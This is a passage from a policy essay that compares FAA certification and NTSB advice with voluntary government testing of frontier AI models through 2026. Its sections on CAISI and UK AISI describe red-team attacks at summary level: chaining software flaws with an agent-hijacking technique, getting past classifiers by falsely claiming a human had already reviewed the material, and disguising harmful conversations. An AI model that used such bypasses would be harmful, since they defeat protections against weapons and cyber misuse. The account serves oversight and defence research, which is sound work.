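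In a 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff. A jury acquitted the only pilot to stand trial. It remains uncertain how much of the failure was deliberate and how much came from engineers in different departments not talking to one another.

The rule in the first section explains why the FAA's veto gave so little protection here. If the regulator does not know about a fault, the chance p that it holds the product back is close to zero, however strong its powers are.

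A veto also gives the company a reason to disclose less. As an invented example, if a hold would cost a manufacturer $1 billion, and fully describing a new system would raise the chance of a hold from 1% to 20%, full disclosure would add $190 million to the manufacturer's expected costs. An approval regime needs ways to offset this, such as penalties for hiding information or reviewers who run their own tests. Advisory testers pose less of a threat, so developers may be more open with them.

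The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to design changes that improved safety. This seems right. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a military tanker that compared two sensors, so a safer design was available and fairly cheap. But the FAA might still have accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots, because the agency's guidance on reaction times dated from the 1960s.

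### Two crashes and a 20-month grounding

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly replaced angle sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. According to the House Transportation Committee, a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention this.

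The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that told crews how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. It now knew much more about MCAS, and in December its staff estimated that, without a software change, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The agency believed the directive had reduced the risk enough to let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and it did so.

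On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

Lack of information therefore explains the FAA's 2017 decision better than its decision after the first crash. In their report, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and a regulator that had grown too close to Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a timeline without assigning blame (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). A second audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (Department of Transportation OIG, 2021). The evidence from 2016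 fits the inspector general's account well. The delay after Lion Air supports the committee's harsher view, since by then the FAA had an alarming estimate from its own staff and full authority to act.

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, activate only once for each high reading, and never overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how an independent team of specialists evaluated the redesign.

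Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the review, which measured how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. The FAA called many of the committee's allegations unsubstantiated.

The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion in compensation, lost production and other expenses. As with Massengill's elixir, a little more work beforehand would have cost far less. Boeing also had more warning than Massengill, because its own test had shown the danger.

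### The 2020 law and the aircraft that followed

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress left the FAA's power to refuse certification largely unchanged and tried to improve the information the agency receives. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical systems before it delegates findings on those systems. It also approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who put improper pressure on those employees face penalties.

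The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule that lets new versions of an aircraft keep older standards. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the auditors thought much work remained.

The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the 737-7 and 737-10 by then, and its chief executive had said the company might cancel the 737-10. Congress waived the deadline in exchange for safety improvements across the MAX fleet. A manufacturer with thousands of workers and hundreds of waiting orders can lobby to change a standard it cannot meet.

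Another dispute concerned the MAX's engine anti-ice system. If pilots left it on for more than about five minutes in dry air, it could overheat the front of the engine housing, and pieces might break off and strike the aircraft. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could certify the 737-7 before the company had a permanent repair. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The accident was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but it drew attention to Boeing's safety record. Senators objected to the exemption, and Boeing withdrew the request at the end of the month.

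Boeing then redesigned the system, and the FAA required the new version before it certified the 737-7 on 3 August 2026, according to FAA (2026). Meanwhile, MAX aircraft with the original system were carrying passengers, with pilots instructed to limit its use. The same fault held up the new model for more than two years but did not ground the aircraft already in service. The FDA has had similar difficulties with drugs already on sale, although grounding hundreds of aircraft would also have disrupted travel for millions of people.

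Boeing workers had failed to reinstall four bolts on the panel that blew out, and the FAA responded by using its power over factories to limit MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and accepted 47 in 2026. A production cap costs a manufacturer revenue every month until its quality improves, without stopping deliveries. The cap's effect is difficult to separate from the effects of the airlines' anger, the new management and the fear of another accident.

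The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated and later returned it. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. They reached similar results, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all of these aircraft, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*.

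This was a sensible way to test delegation, because FAA and Boeing inspectors judged aircraft from the same production lines. But Boeing's employees knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and they may become less strict now that the comparison has ended. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors would have more time to look for defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA will continue to inspect and audit the factories.

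| Aircraft | First delivery originally planned | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 737-7 | 2019 | Certified on 3 August 2026 |
| 737-10 | 2020 | Certified on 20 October 2026 |
| 777X | 2020 | Awaiting certification |

The 737-7 completed 441 test flights, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The 737-10 needed nearly 1,000 and was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the aircraft has an improved angle-of-attack system and that its approval triggered deadlines for changes to the rest of the fleet. Newly certificated 737s must have the added protections from October 2027, and MAX aircraft already in service by October 2029.

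The FAA used its authority over Boeing's 777X, a long-range airliner, before the final decision on certification. In 2021 it refused to start official flight tests, partly because a prototype had pitched unexpectedly and Boeing had not fully shown that it had addressed the cause. The FAA let the first phase of those tests begin in 2024. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay. Boeing has also had trouble with engine durability, so the FAA is not responsible for all of the lost time.

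These delays hurt the public as well as Boeing. Airlines have had to keep older aircraft that burn more fuel, and nobody has measured whether the added safety justifies the delays. Still, the later aircraft are good evidence that conduct has changed. Boeing altered the flight-control software, the warnings and the anti-ice system before the FAA would let it deliver the 737-7.

### The Safety Board: advice without a veto

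The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and waterways. It can recommend that regulators, manufacturers and airlines make changes, but cannot order them to act. Since 1967 it has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted more than 80%.

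This is a very high rate for a body without a veto. The NTSB has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA without asking the FAA's superiors for permission. It doesn't certify aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. It can also demand records and examine wreckage, whereas an AI tester that works by agreement sees only what the developer chooses to provide.

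The board publishes its findings and tracks how each recipient responds. If an airline ignores a recommendation and has a similar accident, journalists and the victims' lawyers can easily find the earlier warning. The board's conclusions about the cause are not admissible in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can use much of the factual evidence its investigators collect.

The Transportation Secretary, who oversees the FAA, must say within 90 days whether the department will adopt an NTSB recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. If the FAA agrees with the recommendation, it can make the change compulsory for every airline. The NTSB cannot refuse approval itself, but it advises an agency that can. CAISI and UK AISI mostly advise the developer, which has no legal duty to reply.

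The adoption rate somewhat overstates the NTSB's influence. The board itself decides whether a response is good enough, and it can count an alternative measure as acceptable. Some recipients would have made the change anyway, especially after a fatal crash in their own industry. The rate also gives a cheap change to a manual the same weight as a new system for thousands of aircraft.

In September 2019, while the MAX was grounded, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urged the FAA to improve how manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots. Engineering News' *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* mentions these recommendations alongside the international review. When the FAA certified the 737-7 in 2026, it said the required changes addressed NTSB recommendations and the 2020 law. The board probably influenced the design, but Boeing could not have delivered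 the aircraft without satisfying the FAA.

Expensive recommendations can take much longer to adopt. In July 1996, vapour in a nearly empty fuel tank exploded aboard TWA flight 800, killing 230 people. That December the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ways to keep such vapour from igniting, such as filling the tank's empty space with nitrogen. Industry advisers considered this too costly. FAA engineers then developed a simpler and cheaper system, and in July 2008 the agency required protection against flammable vapour.

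## AI testing by agreement, 2023 to May 2026

Governments began testing frontier models because developers promised to let them. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft agreed that government agencies could test their next models before and after release. Ten countries and the European Union joined the agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the creation of UK AISI at the summit. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he later told the New York Times in an interview that appears in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

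Nobody published the agreement in detail, so it is hard to say exactly what each company had promised. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the British testers access before a release, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, its most powerful model at the time, without a British test. Its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The UK AI Security Institute was more positive that year. It had tested one frontier model before release and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies.

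In the United States, the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order briefly made part of this compulsory. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard when officials began to apply the requirement in January 2024. Companies therefore had a good deal of freedom over how to run the tests. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

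On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed its first two voluntary agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute getting access to each company's major new models before and after release, and giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. It does not mention any duty for the companies to wait for the results or act on them. The developer still decides which version to provide, how long testers have, whether to fix the problems they find, and when to launch.

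### How a government tests a model

UK AISI cannot test every model. It picks those most likely to be dangerous, judging partly by how much computing power went into training them and how many people will be able to use them. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results.

The testers check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. They also study whether it can act for long periods without human control, and how it affects people's beliefs. For each danger, they assess what the model can do and how hard it is to get past the safeguards. A model that refuses to answer may still be able to give the answer, so the testers ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI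 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described three levels of testing. Worrying or surprising results at one level lead to the next.

| Level | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks on many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Draw out the model's abilities by hand, devise new attacks, and bring in some outside experts | One to two weeks |
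| Elevated | Use full teams of experts, and sometimes compare how people do a task with and without the model | Several weeks |

The institute called this scheme a work in progress. To save time, it designs its tests and drafts its reports before it receives the model.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December 2024. They had access to the early version for a limited period. Staff first ran practice tasks to find problems in their set-up. The early version had trouble using software tools, so they adjusted their prompts, ran the full tests, fixed more problems and reran the tests.

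In one American test, o1 attempted 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. It had ten attempts at each puzzle and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. It solved 45% of the puzzles at least once, and the best of the older models solved 35%, which is a difference of four puzzles. The testers' method for estimating uncertainty gives a standard error for o1's score of

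√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08

or about eight percentage points, so a lead of ten points is only weak evidence that o1 was the better hacker. On a separate British set of 47 challenges, o1 did no better than the best older model at the two lowest levels of difficulty.

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read the American transcripts. The testers gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release and also published a report. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or appropriate for release.

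The testers had no pass mark. An aircraft manufacturer knows in advance how rare each kind of failure must be, but in 2024 the AI Safety Institute was still working out which model abilities should count as unacceptable. Without such a threshold, a developer can't tell from a score of 45% on a set of puzzles whether to delay release.

Testers often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most models. By UK AISI's own figures, a week is enough to run the light tests but not always to check and report the results. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers working this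 fast often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They concede that a longer period can delay the release, and that the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

Testers also lack information that drug and aircraft regulators routinely receive. UK AISI's researchers are not told how developers trained and built the leading models, according to The Star. The researchers share much of their own work only with certain companies and government agencies.

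### Faults that developers fixed in 2025

The best evidence that advisory testing changes what developers do comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July 2025. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release and found two new security flaws. Its staff first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*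 (2025).

The test very probably led to this repair, because the attack needed an unusual mixture of traditional hacking and knowledge of AI, and OpenAI seems not to have found it in its own testing. But CAISI found the flaws in a product that customers were already using, so the government's early access had not kept them out of the release. The repair also took only a day, and the rule in the first section predicts that a developer will make such a quick repair without being forced.

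UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons. OpenAI supplied its internal rules on biological misuse and unreleased versions of the safeguards. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have stopped a real attacker. The two teams met about weekly through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. When the testers found a way through, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again.

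UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers. By the end, the testers still found general methods of getting past all the safeguards, but these took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings along the way, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded. OpenAI did not say how many of the vulnerabilities it had fixed before each launch. It also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on these safeguards, so it might have found some of the vulnerabilities without the government's help.

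Anthropic gave both governments several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for dangerous content. The testers found faults before and after the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could get past one classifier by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes another attack, which disguised harmful conversations so well that the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with all attacks of that kind.

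That redesign is the most substantial change on record from an advisory test. It must have taken more work than a patch, and Anthropic attributes it directly to the testers' discovery. However, the company had already chosen to build the classifiers and wanted them to work. It did not say how long the repairs took or whether the redesign delayed a launch.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in showing that cooperation works. The government testers supported the accounts but added few details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both refer readers to the companies' posts. Still, the faults are specific and embarrassing enough that the companies are unlikely to have invented them.

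These cases count as changed conduct by the standard set out earlier, because the developers altered their designs. Neither company reported postponing a release or dropping a product because of a government tester's findings.

Both companies also found continuous work more useful than a single test before launch. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can change the safeguards at any time, whereas Boeing has to modify hundreds of aircraft. Faults discovered after release are therefore much easier to fix, which weakens the case for delaying a launch over a faulty classifier. Being able to fix a fault later doesn't help if the damage happens before anyone notices it, or if the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

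The repairs have not made the safeguards secure. In May 2026 The Star reported that a UK AISI team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said of the companies, "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

### Releases with late or hurried tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. A spokesperson later told TIME that Google gave the model to UK AISI only after the release. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish a safety report with each major new model, but Fortune (2025) reported two weeks after the launch that the report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was still missing. A short version appeared 22 days after the release. A detailed version followed on 28 April and mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

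In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping them and that UK AISI had tested the model. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers had promised to explain whether and how government institutes took part in testing, but they had not promised to let the institutes test models before release. Google gave that explanation only after journalists had asked more than once.

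Commercial pressure explains the timing of the release better than any test result does. Google called the release "experimental" and said it would publish its safety tests with the finished product. But days after the launch, it offered the model to all its free users to get it "into more people's hands asap". A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reportedly been the only large developer to give the British testers early access, so a developer's past cooperation is a poor guide to what it will do when a rival is ahead.

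The missing test may have made no difference to the model. Google's own evaluation found that the model's hacking abilities had improved significantly but were not yet dangerous. Nobody outside the company could check this finding before the launch.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, the British institute was four months old, the two sides had no settled way of running a test, and the company lost nothing by going ahead. The short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to explain, because by September 2025 Anthropic was working closely with both governments and had praised the benefits of long access. The launch date probably determined how long the testers had. If they had found something serious on the last day, Anthropic would have had to choose between launching on time and fixing the problem, and no published account describes how a developer makes that choice.

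Some developers have also published their own test results late. TIME noted that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and its safety report 22 days later. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by the end of August. These delays show that some developers break voluntary promises about safety information when a launch is more urgent, but they don't show whether a government had tested the products.

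### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release such models widely one day but first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to test these safeguards on a less dangerous model.

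UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for testing. Six days after the announcement, it published results showing that the model could carry out a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

No government ordered this restriction. Anthropic announced it before the UK results were published and explained it by its own view of the model's abilities. The company may have heard some of the findings privately, but the UK test probably didn't cause the restriction. Some people had dismissed the announcement as publicity, and the test helped settle that argument because an independent body could now confirm that the danger was real.

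The restriction shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product without a regulator forcing it to. The rule in the first section can explain this, since a wave of attacks traced to Mythos would have brought lawsuits and ruined Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic may also have acted out of conviction. The restriction also benefited Anthropic, which could show large customers what the model did while appearing responsible. Outsiders cannot separate these motives. The episode also does not show what a less cautious developer would have done, and OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

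Testers given access to one model were not guaranteed access to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### New agreements in May 2026

Mythos changed attitudes in Washington, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI could now test models in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

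NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the public had not yet seen. It said the purpose of sharing the results was "voluntary product improvements". The total includes tests done after release, and NIST did not say how many were done before release, how many found a serious fault, or what developers did about those faults. The total therefore can't be used to judge how often CAISI's testing changed a release.

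The centre was much smaller than the British institute, which had about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, according to The Star. That sum seems to cover several years. The centre's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials reportedly pushed out after four days.

The day before the three companies signed, journalists reported that the White House was considering requiring clearance before release, so the companies had reason to fear stricter rules. Like the crop developers who consult the FDA voluntarily, the companies also had large customers to reassure. Either motive is enough to explain why they signed, but doesn't show how they would respond to a bad result.

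On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, told Fox Business that the White House was studying a possible executive order on models that create security vulnerabilities. Under this much stronger system, developers would release such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government published the original report, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), and Claims Journal reprinted it under the same title that year with the full quotation. CAISI was a possible reviewer, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

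Taken literally, Hassett's comparison meant that AI would need approval before release, as drugs do. Congress had to pass a law to create that requirement for drugs, and an executive order alone cannot create one for AI.

### Could the president compel a test?

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, had addressed that problem the day before in *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). They argued that the president probably could not force developers to submit their models for review. They considered three laws and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would be unlikely to accept stretching either law that far.

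Ball and Frazier spent longer on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used. One part lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Another lets the government encourage production of critical goods with loans and grants. A third lets officials gather information from companies, for instance by inspecting their records, to find weak points in the supplies the country would need in a war. They concluded that none of these powers covers an order to hand over an AI model for vetting. Biden's order had relied on the power to gather information, but it required companies to report their own test results, which is a smaller demand than requiring them to submit the model.

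This reading of the three laws is persuasive, but the authors called it preliminary, and it left out other powers. A month later the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models.

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary test two or three weeks before a model's general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell CISA, the agency that helps protect the country's computer networks. If CISA's director then judged that a specific and significant incident was likely to happen imminently, the agency could draw on an existing fund to help local governments, companies and others find and fix their security weaknesses before the model came out.

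Most advisory testing is useful only if the developer acts on the result. This plan would do some good even if the developer changed nothing, because it would warn the people attackers might target. Its weakness is that small towns and hospitals would have perhaps two weeks to repair their systems after CAISI finished, and many would not manage it.

According to the paper, developers had good reasons to agree. No company would want it reported that it had skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, or want its model blamed for a disputed election. A short test with a fixed end would also be better for developers than a compulsory system, and agreeing to it might persuade politicians that a compulsory system was unnecessary. Developers would want assurances that officials would not leak what they learned.

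Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial counterexample to Ball and Frazier's argument about reputation. Google gave the British testers no early access, and the main public consequence was a critical letter five months later. But that model caused no known disaster, and Ball and Frazier were writing about models powerful enough to cause one. Their argument about avoiding compulsory review depends on developers believing that Congress might act, because Ball and Frazier themselves say the president could not easily impose such review alone.

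Their reasons also apply more strongly to taking the test than to acting on its findings. A company that lets CAISI examine its model avoids the headline about skipping a federal test, whatever it does about the findings. If CAISI keeps the findings private, the company can release the model on schedule and truthfully say that the government tested it.

Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* that by 21 May the White House was preparing an order that would ask developers to submit advanced models to federal agencies for review. The order Trump signed in June kept the review voluntary.

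## June and July 2026: the US government holds back two developers' models without a testing law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release and left the release decision to the developers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers at the White House's request.

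| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes Commerce's letter |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues over the order |
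| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### A voluntary review and a disclaimer

Trump had called off a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could reduce America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

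Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer that shares such a model can work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. The agencies had until 1 August to design this framework, so it did not yet exist when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

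Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The law firm Skadden reads the order the same way in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Another firm, King & Spalding, quotes a White House social media post that denied the government was overseeing AI models at all, saying "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

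The disclaimer limits only what officials can base on section 3 of the order. Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give to government departments, including Commerce's power over exports. The order therefore neither gave Commerce the power it used on 12 June nor took it away.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, knowing this would annoy users.

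Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company shut out Americans too.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) relayed reports that Amazon had given its findings to the administration and that the White House worried about China getting access to the model.

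RANE describes the weakness as a way to reach Mythos 5, while Anthropic calls it a minor bypass of Fable 5. Both descriptions could be honest, since a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would expose the abilities of the model underneath. They disagree about how far the bypass went. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

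If so, the bypass gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but Amazon or Commerce could easily have checked this specific claim.

The ban on foreigners was also poorly suited to the fault, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass. But export-control law deals with destinations and nationalities, so this was the kind of restriction Commerce could attempt.

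### The "is informed" letter

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods and technologies need an export licence. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also write privately to one company to say that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter.

The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concern named customers who may be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and they often come before a public rule. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

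A licence requirement works much like a veto, because the company has to wait until the government approves. For 18 days, Fable 5 was under something close to an approval regime, though one with no required evidence and no published standard for passing.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the fullest account of the legal doubts. The first concerns 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, the regulation Commerce cited, which covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals except lawful US residents, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

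The larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer sends a request, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer. The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and which someone would need in order to copy the model, stay with the company or its cloud provider.

Commerce's letter covered both sending the models abroad and "releasing" them to foreigners. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But when the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release unless the technology is revealed. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. On that reading, Commerce had no authority to bar foreigners in the United States from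 sending requests to Fable 5.

Commerce has two arguments in reply. The first is that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions, can transfer much of a model's ability without transferring its weights. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The second comes from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item.

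The Harvard Law Review essay objects that ordinary software already raises a similar problem under the export rules. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release of technology. The essay adds that Commerce's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

Distillation seems the better of Commerce's two arguments, because Anthropic itself says it happens. But it would justify limits on bulk questioning much more easily than a ban on every foreign user. The order was easier to defend for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since access to the weights probably is a release.

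Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section gives Commerce a plausible reason to act quickly, but the controls still have to apply to an export.

Anthropic might have relied on an exception for software that has been widely disseminated. But that argument is hard to reconcile with the main objection, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

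Other legal options looked no easier. Commerce could have put the models on its public list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but the law authorizing them exempts "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers.

Legion Legaltech raised that protection in its lawsuit, filed in Washington on 23 June, and also argued that access to a hosted model is not a release. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, had complied with them and negotiated.

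### What Anthropic changed

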